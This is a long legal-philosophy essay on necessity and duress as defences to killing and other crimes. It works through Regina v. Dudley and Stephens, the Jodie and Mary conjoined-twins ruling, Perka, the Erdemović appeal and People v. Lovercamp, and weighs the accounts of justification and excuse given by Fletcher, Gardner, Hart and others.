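On 5 July 1884 a storm wrecked the English yacht *Mignonette* 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope, and the crew of four took to an open boat. They were Thomas Dudley, the captain; Edwin Stephens; a seaman named Brooks; and Richard Parker, a boy of seventeen. They had no water, and their only food was two one-pound tins of turnips. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which lasted until the twelfth, and after that they had only the rain they caught in their capes. On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested to Brooks that they sacrifice someone to save the rest. Brooks objected. Dudley later proposed drawing lots, and Brooks refused again. Nobody asked Parker, who had been drinking sea water and lay helpless in the bottom of the boat. On the twentieth day, with no ship in sight, Dudley prayed for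 forgiveness, told the boy his time had come and put a knife into his throat. All three men ate the body, and four days later a passing ship picked them up.

The men freely admitted what they had done, and the Crown charged Dudley and Stephens with murder. Sir Henry Brooke, an English judge who once had to decide whether necessity could ever justify a killing, says in his lecture *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case* (2015) that judges were worried about cannibalism at sea and expected an Exeter jury to acquit. The jurors therefore returned only a special verdict, which states the facts and leaves the law to the court. According to *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens*, they found that the men would probably have died within four days if they had not eaten Parker, and that Parker, who was weaker, would probably have died before them. They also found that if someone had to die, there was no more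 need to kill Parker than to kill one of the men.

Counsel for Dudley and Stephens argued that a person may save his own life by killing someone who is not threatening it. Their best authority was Francis Bacon, who had written that a shipwrecked man may push another off a plank to save himself. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, answered for a court of five judges that Bacon had cited nobody, and that the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale had refused to let hunger excuse even theft. Preserving one's life is usually a duty, Coleridge said, but soldiers and ships' captains sometimes have a higher duty to give it up. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" Under counsel's rule, the judge would be the man who stood to gain by the killing, and here that man had picked the youngest and weakest person in the boat. The court sentenced both men to death, but the Crown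 commuted the sentence to six months' imprisonment.

Coleridge dealt with a single plea of "necessity", but the word covers two claims. One is that killing Parker prevented more harm than it caused, which would justify the killing as the lesser of two evils. The other is that nobody could fairly have expected starving men to refrain from killing, which would excuse them on the ground of personal necessity even if the killing was wrong.

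### Counting the lives

Counting lives supports Dudley's case. On the jury's findings, all four men would probably have died if they had killed nobody, and killing Parker saved three. Coleridge objected that a ship might have come the next day, which would have made the killing pointless, but the count can include that possibility. Let p be the chance that a ship comes while all four are still alive, and q the chance that one comes only in the extra days that eating the body makes possible. Killing Parker saves three people in either case, so the expected number of survivors is 3(p + q). Waiting saves all four if the ship comes early and nobody if it comes late, so the expected number is 4p. Killing therefore saves more people on average whenever q is more than a third of p. If both chances are one in ten, the average is 0.6 survivors with killing and 0.4 with waiting.

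This calculation leaves out the option of waiting. If Parker was likely to die first, the men could have eaten his body without killing anyone. The jury nevertheless found "no appreciable chance of saving life" except by killing, and did not explain how this fits with its finding that Parker was likely to die first.

Even if counting lives favours killing, Mr Justice Grove, who sat with Coleridge, thought this justification proved too much. In a note at the end of the fuller law report, the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, he wrote that if the men were justified in killing Parker, then without a rescue two of the three survivors would have been justified in killing the third, and the stronger of the last two in killing the weaker. Three people might then justifiably be killed to give a fourth a chance of survival. Counting lives does favour each of these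 killings, because otherwise everyone left in the boat dies. But someone who believes in counting lives can accept Grove's conclusion, since one survivor is better than none.

It is harder to explain how the number of lives saved could determine whom to kill. Killing Dudley would also have saved three people. If the numbers alone justified killing Parker, they would equally have justified Parker in killing Dudley, had he been strong enough. Yet on the traditional view nobody may use force against a justified act, so Parker would have had a right to kill Dudley but no right to push Dudley's knife away. Drawing lots would at least have chosen a victim without anyone comparing the value of the four lives. Coleridge read the American decision *United States v. Holmes* (1842) as requiring sailors to choose by ballot whom to throw overboard, which he found "somewhat strange". A lottery that all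 four had agreed to would have been much fairer than what happened, but Dudley and Stephens never held one.

The trolley case, which philosophers often discuss, seems to support counting lives. In Cohan's version, a man called Edward can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, and many people think that he may do so. But Cohan observes in *Homicide by Necessity* that courts have been reluctant to reach such conclusions in real cases, because they doubt that society benefits from the intentional killing of innocent people and have no way to measure the comparative value of lives.

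The trolley case also differs from the boat because Edward's plan would still succeed if the worker on the side track jumped clear, whereas the men in the boat needed Parker's body to avoid starving. The doctrine of double effect relies on this difference. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they merely foresee when it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. Lyons, who discusses the doctrine in connection with Dudley's case, complains that legal theorists tend to ignore or dismiss it. But even someone who rejects the doctrine can see that Parker posed no danger to the others. They used him to save themselves without asking him, and the fact that this saved more lives than it took does not explain what entitled them to do it.

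### Whether the men could have held out

Even if saving more lives did not justify the killing, Dudley and Stephens could still have an excuse. Dudley was physically able to refrain from killing, so the question is a moral one about what anyone could fairly have expected of them. The harms on each side affect the answer but do not settle it. Fletcher suggests in *Excuse* that a court would probably excuse perjury committed to avoid great bodily harm, but not maiming several people to avoid a minor injury. The man on Bacon's plank, who saves his own life by taking another's, could therefore be excused even though his act brings no overall benefit. Fletcher also requires that the person not be responsible for the emergency, and nobody suggested that Dudley had caused the storm. Someone on hunger strike, by contrast, can't plead starvation as an excuse for stealing food.

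Coleridge came close to granting the excuse. He said the men's sufferings "might break down the bodily power of the strongest man", and he admitted that judges must often set standards "we cannot reach ourselves". This is a good answer to someone who says the killing was right, because a standard can be correct even if few people would meet it. But it does not adequately answer someone who admits the killing was wrong and asks why the men should hang for failing where their judges might have failed too.

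The reply that convictions make other people behave better is weak here. Fletcher describes it as a utilitarian argument for ignoring excuses, in which punishment provides moral instruction and the benefit to the many outweighs the harm to the few who are punished. But men who expect to starve within four days have little reason to fear a hanging that may never happen, as Kant had said of the man on the plank.

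Brooks's conduct is better evidence against the excuse. He was as hungry as the others and twice refused to agree to a killing, which suggests that a person in that boat could hold out. Still, he ate with the rest, and nobody knows what he would have done if Dudley had given up the idea. Dudley and Stephens also talked about killing someone for two days before they did it, which makes the killing look less like a collapse of will, although starvation is slow and the pressure on them kept growing.

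In effect, the Crown accepted part of the excuse as mitigation. A six-month sentence for murder suggests that officials did not think the men deserved the ordinary penalty, while the conviction preserved the rule against killing innocent people. Coleridge favoured this approach, saying that the sovereign could show mercy if the law was too severe. But it made the men depend on a favour for something that justice required, if Fletcher is right about excuses.

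### The American and German provisions

To use the lesser-evils defence in section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a defendant must believe that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm or evil, and that harm must be "greater than that sought to be prevented by the law" defining the offence, as quoted in a Lumen Learning course text. A textbook section on vLex explains that the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater. This partly answers Coleridge's question about who is to be the judge. But the Code has had less influence on this point than its fame suggests. Hoffheimer reports in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have never enacted a general necessity defence, and that the states that have enacted one restrict it significantly.

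The German Criminal Code puts the two defences in separate sections. Under section 34, an act is not unlawful if "the protected interest substantially outweighs the one interfered with". Under section 35, the act remains unlawful, but the person "acts without guilt".

| | Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | German section 34 | German section 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of defence | Justification | Justification | Excuse |
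| Comparison of harms | The harm avoided must be greater | The interest protected must be substantially weightier | The section requires none |
| Danger | The section does not say that it must be imminent | Present, and not otherwise avoidable | Present, and not otherwise avoidable |
| Whom the person may save | Anyone | Anyone | The person, a relative or someone close |

The wording of section 3.02 does not exclude killing, so an American jury applying it could find that three lives outweigh one. A German court would almost certainly reject that argument, because German lawyers generally hold that no number of innocent lives outweighs another innocent life. It would then consider an excuse under section 35. Fletcher writes that German courts would have considered excusing Dudley and Stephens, and that French law also accepts starvation as a possible excuse for homicide.

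Section 35 might not have treated Dudley and Stephens equally. It denies the excuse to people who could be expected to accept the danger, for example because they caused it or stood in a special legal relationship. Coleridge mentioned a captain's duty to his crew, and a German court might ask whether that duty required more of Dudley, as captain, than of Stephens.

The choice between these provisions affects what an outsider may do. Suppose there had been a fifth man in the boat who had his own food, was in no danger and barely knew the others. If killing Parker was justified, this man could have done it for them. If it was only excused, he would need his own excuse, and section 35 would not give him one, because he would not be killing to save himself or anyone close to him.

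### Smugglers in bad weather

A century after Dudley's trial, a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and took shelter on the coast of Vancouver Island. It ran aground, and the captain, fearing it would capsize, ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Canadian police seized more than 33 tons of marijuana, and prosecutors charged the crew with importing it and possessing it for trafficking. The crew pleaded necessity, since they had never meant to bring the drugs into Canada, and a jury acquitted them.

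In *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial because the trial judge had failed to ask the jury whether the crew had any reasonable legal alternative. But the court rejected the prosecution's argument that smugglers cannot plead necessity. The crew's voyage had not been illegal under Canadian law when the emergency arose, and the court said they could have pleaded necessity even if it had been.

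Mr Justice Dickson, writing for four of the five judges, held that necessity is an excuse. According to Galloway's *Necessity as a Justification*, he refused to treat it as a justification because judges who weighed the benefits of breaking a law against those of obeying it would be second-guessing the legislature, and because people would start breaking laws that conflicted with their own ideas of the greater good. He based the excuse on what lawyers call moral involuntariness. In his example, a lost climber who is freezing to death breaks into a mountain cabin. The climber can control his body, but he has no real choice. The case digest *Perka v The Queen* quotes Dickson as writing that such an act "was wrong but it is excused because it was realistically unavoidable".

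Dickson allowed the excuse only if the danger is clear and imminent, obeying the law is demonstrably impossible, and the harm done is less than the harm avoided. The last condition comes from another of Fletcher's examples, in which someone blows up a city to avoid a broken finger. It makes the Canadian excuse narrower than Fletcher's. The man on Bacon's plank would not qualify, because he does as much harm as he avoids.

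Galloway finds this combination of conditions bizarre, asking why it should matter whether the climber chose the lesser evil if he had no real choice. He overstates the problem. Dickson measured involuntariness by the resistance that society expects, and we expect a person to resist much harder when a city is at stake. Comparing the harms therefore helps determine whether the pressure was enough. But making this comparison a fixed limit is hard to defend because, as Galloway says, torture could drive a decent person to destroy something worth far more than his own relief.

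Galloway's point about altruists is more damaging to Dickson's view. If the climber is safe and warm but breaks into the cabin to get help for someone else, Dickson would have to say that instinct compelled him, yet we admire him because he chose to help. Berger, in *A Choice Among Values*, also rejects moral involuntariness and argues that necessity is a justification. Galloway also finds a passage in which Dickson seems to call a driver justified for speeding to hospital with an accident victim, which contradicts Dickson's main conclusion.

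Madam Justice Wilson, who wrote separately, accepted that necessity can be an excuse but wanted the law to allow it as a justification too. She would have limited the justification to people who break one law to carry out a weightier legal duty. Someone who breaks the law to save a person he is legally bound to rescue would qualify. This limit answers Dickson's worry that people will act on their private views of the greater good, but it excludes the generous climber, who has no legal duty to the stranger.

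Wilson would not have considered Dudley's killing of his shipmate justified. She wrote that a court cannot assess rights by a "mere utilitarian calculation" of lives saved and lost, and that taking a life is the most extreme violation of a right. In her view, a person who killed from necessity could at most plead an excuse based on self-preservation.

### The conjoined twins

In 2000, the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate the conjoined twins whose case Simester discusses. The court called them Jodie and Mary. They were joined at the pelvis, and Mary's heart and lungs were so poor that she lived on blood pumped by Jodie's heart, which would fail under the strain within months. Separation would kill Mary within minutes but give Jodie a good chance of a normal life. The parents, devout Catholics, refused consent because they could not agree to kill one daughter to save the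 other. The hospital asked the courts whether the surgeons could lawfully operate.

In *In re A (Children)* (2001), all three Court of Appeal judges held that surgeons could lawfully separate the conjoined twins Jodie and Mary to save Jodie, although the operation would kill Mary. Their reasons differed. Lord Justice Ward argued that the doctors had a duty to Mary not to operate and a duty to Jodie to operate, so the law had to let them choose the lesser evil. He added that Mary, though blameless, was killing Jodie, and he compared the operation to shooting a six-year-old who was firing a gun at other children in a playground. The other two judges did not accept this comparison. Lord Justice Robert Walker emphasized that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie. He reasoned that Mary's death, though certain, would occur because her own body could not keep her alive.

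Brooke, the third judge, relied on necessity, applying three conditions from the Victorian judge James Stephen: the act must be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, it must go no further than necessary, and the harm it does must not be disproportionate. Coleridge had asked how anyone could choose a victim, and Brooke answered that nobody had to choose Mary, because she was "self-designated for a very early death". Coleridge had also feared a complete divorce of law from morality. But sincere people disagreed about whether separating the twins or leaving them joined was immoral, and Brooke thought a court could not decide between these views.

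The judges did not decide only by counting lives. The operation would save one of two children who would otherwise both die, which is no better a count than in the last killing of Grove's sequence. The likelihood of an early death can't fully explain the difference either, since the jury thought that Parker, too, would be the first to die. But Parker would have lived if a ship had come in time, whereas nothing could have saved Mary. He also posed no threat to the others, while Mary's dependence on her sister was killing them both. The surgeons had nothing to gain, so Coleridge's objection to letting the beneficiary decide did not apply to them.

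Two other cases that Brooke considered have some of these features. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, a young man froze with fear on the rope ladder that was the only way out for dozens of people. After ten minutes an army corporal told others to push him off, and many passengers then climbed to safety. In the other case, a climber named Yates was holding his fallen partner, Simpson, on a rope and was about to be dragged over the cliff. He cut the rope, and both men survived. The man on the ladder and Simpson were part of the danger, though neither was at fault. Nobody needed their bodies or had to pick them from a group of people who would have served equally well. Such acts are much easier to justify than killing Parker, but Yates, unlike the corporal or the surgeons, was also saving himself.

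The surgeons could hardly have relied on an excuse, because they were calm and in no danger, and they asked for permission first. A court can excuse someone who has broken under pressure, but it can't sensibly give people permission in advance to do so. Brooke wrote that English criminal law makes no clear distinction between justification and excuse, yet his own judgment depends on one. He distinguished cases in which pressure overwhelms a person's will from cases of "pure necessity", in which the person claims to have made the right choice between two evils, and the operation had to be one of the latter.

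Ward tried to limit the ruling to cases where one person's continued existence will inevitably kill another within a short time, where the first person can't survive independently under any circumstances, and where the second can. *Necessity and Death* still objects, arguing that necessity should never cover intentional killing. It prefers *Latimer*, a 2001 decision in which the Supreme Court of Canada continued to treat necessity as an excuse. The surgeons separated the twins that November, and Mary died. Her mother said afterwards that the parents were upset to have lost but glad that the judges had decided, because they had not had to say yes to killing Mary themselves. Jodie went home the following June, and in 2014, aged fourteen, she was healthy and hoping to become a doctor.

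### Why the danger must be imminent

The defences of lesser evils and personal necessity both usually require imminent danger, but Fletcher gives different reasons for the requirement. In lesser-evils cases, such as his pipeline example in *Justification*, it stops private citizens from overruling the legislature. In personal necessity cases, it helps to show that the pressure overwhelmed the person's freedom to choose.

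Section 3.02 leaves out the word "imminent", but Hawaii added it when it copied the section, as the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* shows. In *Perka*, Wilson doubted that acting in haste rather than after reflection could change whether an act was right. She was right about the act itself, but haste matters to Fletcher's question of who should decide, because in an emergency there may be no time to ask anyone else.

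The lifeboat case meets the emergency requirement, whichever reason is given for it. The men were probably more than a thousand miles from land, with no authority to consult, and they expected to die within days. The twins' case meets it less well. Jodie had months to live without surgery, and Brooke said in the Court of Appeal that the principle is "one of necessity, not emergency". Fletcher's reason for limiting lesser evils to emergencies hardly applied, however, because the doctors had used the time to ask a court. If they had operated without asking, those months would have counted against them, because they could not have claimed that there was no time to go to a judge or that fear had left them no choice.

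## Whether a soldier who kills under threat of death has an excuse

Duress differs from personal necessity in that whoever makes the threat has usually chosen the crime as well, whereas nobody had starved the men in the lifeboat in order to get Parker killed.

On 16 July 1995, five days after the Bosnian Serb army entered Srebrenica, Dražen Erdemović and seven other soldiers went to a farm near Pilica in eastern Bosnia. He was a 23-year-old private in that army, although he was a Bosnian Croat. At the farm, the soldiers learned that buses would bring Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica for them to shoot. Erdemović objected. Brano Gojković, who commanded the squad, told him that he could hand over his rifle and stand in line with the prisoners. From ten in the morning until three in the afternoon, guards led the prisoners out in groups of ten and the squad shot them from behind.

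In *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Judgement* (1997), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, put the number of dead at about 1,200. Erdemović thought he had killed about seventy of them. He had tried to spare a man who said he had saved Serbs, but Gojković wanted no witnesses. Afterwards a lieutenant colonel ordered the squad to shoot some 500 more prisoners in a public building. Erdemović refused, and three comrades backed him. He survived, but others killed the prisoners.

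Dražen Erdemović confessed before any authority was looking for him, and in May 1996 he pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity. But he added, "If I had refused, I would have been killed together with the victims", and said that he had feared for his wife and baby son. The trial judges sentenced him to ten years. They did not reduce the sentence on account of the threat, because his own testimony was the only evidence of it.

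On appeal, the judges themselves asked whether Erdemović had really pleaded guilty. Someone who admits a killing but claims a complete defence has not admitted guilt, so they had to decide whether duress could be one. By three votes to two, they held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier charged with a war crime or crime against humanity that involves killing innocent people. They also sent the case back for a new plea, because he had not understood what he was giving up by pleading guilty.

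### The majority and the dissent

*Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah* (1997), by two of the three judges in the majority, found that the world's legal systems gave no common answer. Countries in the civil-law tradition generally allow duress as a defence to murder, while England and most countries that follow English law do not. The two judges therefore decided on grounds of policy. English judges had warned that a gang leader could give his whole gang immunity by terrorising it, since every member could truthfully say that he would have been killed for disobeying. McDonald and Vohrah thought the danger was greater in war, where commanders often threaten soldiers who hesitate.

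This is not a very strong argument about deterrence. The commander who makes the threat is guilty whatever happens to the soldier, and the prospect of a later trial would deter the soldier no more than it would have deterred the men in the lifeboat. The argument is stronger when it concerns proof. In 1954, a court in Dortmund accepted that all but one of nineteen German policemen had acted under duress when their company shot 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto. Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, relies on the legal reasoning in such cases but has serious misgivings about whether the facts behind most of them were true. If whole units can plead fear, many of the pleas will be false. But a court can demand good evidence without turning away a defendant who has it.

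Cassese, who presided over the appeal, thought the majority should not have decided the case on policy grounds. He argued that international law already had a general rule on duress, and that it applied because nobody had shown an exception for killing. The rule has four conditions: an immediate threat to life or limb, no other adequate way to avert it, a crime not disproportionate to the threat, and a defendant who did not bring the situation on himself. The criminal law of the former Yugoslavia also allowed the defence for any crime, and a soldier from there could have relied on that law.

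Proportionality is the hardest condition to meet when the crime is murder. Cassese doubted that a man who kills an innocent person to save himself could ever satisfy it, because no judge can rank one life below another. But he made an exception for victims who would die whatever the defendant did. If Erdemović had joined the prisoners in the line, the rest of the squad would have shot them anyway, and one more person would have died. An Italian court had acquitted a man called Masetti on this reasoning after he organised the execution of two partisans.

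McDonald and Vohrah called this approach a "half-way house". It acquits a soldier whose victims would have been killed anyway, but it convicts one who shoots innocent people because someone will otherwise kill his child. If duress excuses people because nobody can reasonably expect them to give up their lives or their children, it should not matter what would otherwise have happened to the victims.

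This is a good objection, and it exposes an ambiguity in Cassese's view. He calls duress an excuse, but he asks whether the crime was the lesser of two evils, which is a test for a justification. Erdemović can hardly have been justified. If he had been, then on the traditional view a prisoner who seized a rifle to stop him would have had no right to use it. But the victims' fate can still matter to an excuse, because we can more reasonably expect a man to die if his death would save seventy others than if it would save no one.

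One weakness of the argument from futility is that everyone in a firing squad can use it. Each of the eight men can say that the other seven would have done the killing, and if that excuses one of them, it excuses them all. At the public building, four men refused together and survived, so refusal was sometimes possible, but the 500 prisoners were still killed, which supports the argument from futility.

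The majority answered the objection that their ruling was harsh by pointing to mitigation. They wrote that a judge who must either convict or acquit may seem to demand heroism, but a court can recognise human frailty in the sentence, and in some cases can impose no punishment. Cassese replied that when a court convicts a person, however light the sentence, it tells him that he should have acted differently. He described a concentration camp inmate whom guards order to kill another prisoner, already half beaten to death, or have his own eyes gouged out. Cassese could not see how a court could call that man a criminal. The example is persuasive, but it does not involve a soldier, and the majority had confined their ruling to soldiers.

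In January 1998 Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime. The prosecution now agreed that he had acted under threat of death, and the new judges found a real risk that he would have been killed. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović, Sentencing Judgement* (1998), they gave him five years, two fewer than both sides had recommended. They also counted in his favour his youth, his remorse and his help to investigators, who first learned of the killings at the farm from him. Neither side appealed, and according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*, he went to Norway that August to serve his sentence.

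Five years is a very short sentence for seventy killings, though not a token one. The judges did not say how much of the reduction was due to the threat, so we cannot tell from the sentence how far they thought he could have done otherwise. They did not have to say, because the appeal ruling had already settled that duress could only mitigate. Whether duress should have excused him depends on why pressure excuses anyone.

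### Why pressure excuses

On Fletcher's account, someone who gives way to enough pressure has done wrong, but the act is not fairly attributable to him. To be excused on this account, Erdemović would have to show that the threat left him so little choice that it would be unfair to hold the killings against him, and that he had not got himself into the danger. He could not argue that he made no choice at all. McDonald and Vohrah quote a British judge, Lord Kilbrandon, who said that a man who yields to a threat makes "a calculated decision to do what he knows to be wrong", and the sentencing judges likewise thought that Erdemović had weighed his options.

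He had some evidence on the second point. He said he had chosen his unit because it dealt with explosives and "old iron" rather than killing. It included other soldiers who were not Serbs, and at the time it had no reputation for brutality. On the first point, both the threat and the crime were as serious as any could be, and Fletcher lets the harms on each side affect how much resistance we can expect. Fletcher does not automatically expect more of a soldier than of anyone else. In German law, that higher expectation comes from a separate exception in the code for special legal relationships.

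H. L. A. Hart asked whether the person had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. Gardner reports that Hart based his argument on the rule of law, holding that people should be able to steer their lives so as to avoid punishment and that those who cannot obey lack that chance. On this test, Erdemović's good record makes it harder for him to plead incapacity than it would be for a more timid man without one. He had once helped Serb civilians escape from the Tuzla area, for which Croat soldiers beat him and apparently jailed him. He had also stopped his fellow soldiers from killing a former comrade, and had defied his unit's commander and lost his rank. The sentencing judges cited several of these episodes to show that he could take positive action.

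He had less opportunity to refuse at the farm, where refusing would probably have got him killed, than at the public building, where three comrades supported him. Under Hart's test, soldiers, officials or experts may also be held to a higher standard, but only if training has made them more capable. A soldier who still panics easily despite the same training would be held to a lower standard.

Gardner rejects the capacity view in *The Gist of Excuses*. In his example, intelligence officers have warned a young soldier at a checkpoint to expect an attack. A motorist reaches for her papers, and the soldier, thinking she is reaching for a gun, shoots her dead. Followers of the capacity view would ask how level-headed someone so young and inexperienced could be, whereas Gardner would ask how level-headed a soldier at a checkpoint should be. If this soldier can't be that level-headed, he is unfit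 for the job, and pleading that he is unfit does not make his action reflect any better on him.

This rests on Gardner's argument that nobody has an unused capacity for courage. He says a brave person sees danger partly as a challenge, while someone who shrinks from it does not. That person may learn courage later, or surprise everyone by acting bravely tomorrow, but he lacks it now. And if someone has too little willpower to be brave, Gardner asks why we should not expect him to have more.

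Erdemović's conduct makes this hard to accept in full. He gave in when he was alone but refused when three others supported him, apparently within a day. It seems more natural to say that his circumstances had changed than that he had become braver. Gardner could reply that courage which depends on company is a lesser degree of courage. But Gardner has argued only against relying on capacity, so Hart's other requirement, a fair opportunity, still stands.

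In Gardner's own view, people have an excuse when they lived up to what we are entitled to expect of someone in their role. A sergeant must keep calmer than a new recruit, because a soldier's role changes with rank and training. Gardner would judge a climber who cuts the rope, as Yates did, by how dependable climbers should be, and a police officer who kills on duty by the courage and restraint police should have. When an excuse depends on skill instead of character, experts must meet the standards of their expertise. Of all these accounts, Gardner's most clearly sets higher standards for soldiers, officials and experts. Because it is based on roles, it might even be extended to companies.

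In Erdemović's defence, a witness testified that he was not the sort of person to kill of his own free will. Some philosophers think an excuse shows just that the act was out of character. Gardner disagrees, because even a first act of cowardice shows a person in a cowardly light. He thinks such evidence can be a reason for mercy at sentencing if the person feels remorse, which is roughly how the judges used it in 1998.

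McDonald and Vohrah reasoned much as Gardner does when they wrote that soldiers must show more fortitude than civilians because the risk of violent death comes with the job. But they concluded from this higher standard that soldiers should have no defence at all, even though some soldiers could still meet it. The two judges also limited the point to cases where soldiers' own lives are at stake. Military training prepares people to take that risk, but hardly to let someone kill their children. Erdemović said repeatedly that he had been more afraid for his family, and said he would have tried to run if he had been alone.

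On Gardner's account, Erdemović would therefore have an excuse only if he could show that he was as brave as a private soldier should be when his wife and son were also in danger. His first refusal, his attempt to spare one man and his later defiance all count in his favour. The fact that he went on shooting for five hours counts most against him. A court might well have decided that a good soldier would have found some way to stop. But it would have had to judge his particular conduct and circumstances that day, and Cassese was right that this needed a trial.

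The philosopher Paulina Sliwa wrote in 2019 that even a successful excuse leaves a "moral residue", something for the person to apologise for, make amends for and feel distress about, and that this makes most sense if the person is responsible for a wrong. On her account, an excuse shows that the wrongful act came from a morally adequate intention. Erdemović would have to show that he shot to protect his family and himself and not, for example, out of hatred or ambition. The evidence for this is good. It is harder to say whether his intention was adequate, since protecting one's family is admirable but killing seventy strangers to do it may not be. Her account sets no special test for soldiers, unless their duties affect which intentions count as adequate.

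Sliwa's residue is a problem for a common picture of blame, which van Loon (2023) criticizes in *The Grounds of Excuses*. According to this picture, people deserve blame if they did something objectionable and were responsible for it, so an excuse would have to remove one of these conditions. But if the act was not objectionable, the person has a justification, and if the person was not responsible, there is nothing to excuse. In van Loon's example, a scientist puts a chip in Carmen's brain and makes her set fire to a forest. Supporters of the common picture call Carmen excused, but in Gardner's terms she is exempt. Erdemović, by contrast, knew what he was doing and had reasons for doing it.

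Van Loon concludes that excuses remove neither wrongness nor responsibility, and so leave blameworthiness intact. On this view, excusing is something one person does for another, not a condition that the excused person meets. Erdemović would therefore not have to disprove his blameworthiness. He would need to give others grounds to excuse him, and it is not obvious who they would be, since his victims are dead and their families may not want to excuse him. The account also leaves open whether it should be harder for soldiers to be excused than for civilians. As a theory of criminal defences it has a serious drawback, because a defendant with a good excuse is entitled to an acquittal, whether or not anyone wants to grant it.

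A simpler response is to add a third condition for blame. Van Loon finds one in the work of Erin Kelly, who thinks an excuse shows that we could not reasonably have expected the person to act from the right motives in those circumstances. Gardner's account fits here too. He says that people need excuses because what they did was wrongful, although van Loon lists him among the writers who think an excused act is not wrong. If blame requires that a person fell short of what others could fairly expect, an excuse can remove blame even when the act was wrong and the person was responsible for it.

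### Whether it is better to be justified

Gardner thinks a self-respecting person would rank the pleas. She would most like to have done nothing wrong. If she did do wrong, she would want a justification, and failing that, an excuse. Last comes an exemption, which Gardner calls an admission of defeat, as with the abused wife who would rather plead provocation than mental illness. He is surprised that lawyers assume all acquittals are equally good, as though defendants had no self-respect.

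Erdemović's lawyer argued for both an excuse and something close to an exemption. On appeal, he said that his client had acted under duress and was also not accountable, because the order had shattered his personality. The lawyer had earlier suggested a temporary mental disorder. On Gardner's view the two pleas conflict, though a lawyer may sensibly try both. A defendant who claims duress gives reasons for shooting, such as a wife and a baby, while a claim of disorder implies that no such reasons explain what happened. Erdemović himself always gave the reasons, and nobody raised the disorder again in 1998.

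The case also complicates Gardner's ranking, which puts justification at the top. Erdemović told the court he was sorry for all the victims of the war, and it is hard to imagine him wanting to hear that the shootings had been right. He could wish the facts had been different, so that he had nothing to regret, without wanting a court to call what he did justified. Similarly, at the bottom of the ranking, someone who really was ill loses nothing worth having by saying so, and may show more self-respect by telling the truth than by claiming to have been reasonable.

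In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, Edwards reverses Gardner's order of explanation but does not challenge this ranking. Someone can consistently think that we must understand excuses before justifications and still prefer being justified to being excused.

Douglas Husak asked why anyone would explain excuses through justification. He also raised a problem for the usual view that nobody can have both a justification and an excuse for the same act. Suppose a commander threatens to kill a soldier unless he shoots a man who, as the soldier knows, is about to blow up a crowded market. The soldier shoots both to save himself and to protect the people in the market, and either reason would have been enough. He seems to have both a justification and an excuse. McBride, in *Justifications and Excuses*, agrees that such cases are a crippling problem for the usual view. Baron replied to Husak in *Is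 Justification (Somehow) Prior to Excuse?* (2005) that justification and excuse exclude each other, except when a defence is partial, borderline or a hybrid.

Edwards expects the conditions of the two defences to overlap and a court to acquit the soldier either way, so this example is much less troubling on that account.

The order of the two questions mattered more in The Hague. Cassese's version of duress looks like one of Baron's hybrids, because it requires both extreme pressure and a choice of the lesser evil. He therefore asked whether the prisoners would have died anyway before a court could consider what to expect of a frightened private. If an excuse does not depend on first settling what would have been justified, a court could have gone straight to Erdemović's fear, his family and the five hours of shooting, and treated the prisoners' fate as one more fact to consider.

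## Who may stop or help a prisoner escaping from danger

Marsha Lovercamp and a fellow inmate named Wynashe had been at the California Rehabilitation Center for about two and a half months when they ran away. According to the evidence they offered at trial, a group of inmates had threatened them throughout that time, telling them to have sex or fight. The two women complained several times, but the authorities did nothing. On the day of the escape, ten or fifteen of the group repeated the demand. After a fight, the group told the women that they would be meeting again. Both women feared for their lives, and Wynashe also wanted to protect Lovercamp, who had the intelligence of a twelve-year-old. They left and were captured in a hayfield a few yards away.

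The trial judge refused to let the jury hear this evidence, and the jury convicted both women of escape. The California Court of Appeal reversed Lovercamp's conviction in *People v. Lovercamp* (1974). The court began with Matthew Hale, who had written that if a prisoner leaves a burning prison to save his life, the necessity "excuseth the felony". But later courts had refused the defence to prisoners who fled vermin, bad food and brutal guards. In Missouri, inmates had repeatedly raped a man named Green, and the officials he complained to said that he could fight back, give in or "go over the fence". He escaped, and the state's supreme court upheld his conviction because he had had several hours to report the latest threat.

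The California judges allowed the defence under strict conditions. Someone must have made a specific threat to kill, seriously injure or sexually attack the prisoner, and the danger must be immediate. The prisoner must have no time to complain to the authorities, or a history of complaints that makes another one pointless, and must have no time or opportunity to go to court. The prisoner must use no force against prison staff or other innocent people, and must report to the authorities immediately after reaching safety. Lovercamp had barely got away, so nobody could tell whether she would have reported, and the judges left that question to a new jury.

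Fletcher places such escapes between duress and personal necessity. Another person threatens the prisoner, as in duress, but the prisoner flees instead of doing what that person demands.

### What the guards may do

In *Excuse*, Fletcher uses prison escapes to show why it matters whether a defence is a justification or an excuse. Suppose the guards know why the two women are running. Guards may use reasonable and necessary force to keep order in the prison, but only against unlawful challenges to that order. They could not use force to block a prisoner's lawful transfer elsewhere. So they may stop the women only if the escape is unlawful. They have no right to resist a justified escape, because it is lawful, but they may resist one that is only excused, because it is still unlawful even though a court should not punish the women. Fletcher thinks most people would agree that guards have a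 right, and a duty, to stop prisoners who flee even dire conditions, with a possible exception for a fire. He concludes that the defence must be an excuse.

Fletcher first decides what the guards may do and then infers the type of defence. So a guard who is unsure whether she may stop Lovercamp can't find out by asking whether the escape is excused, because his classification of the escape depends on whether she may stop it.

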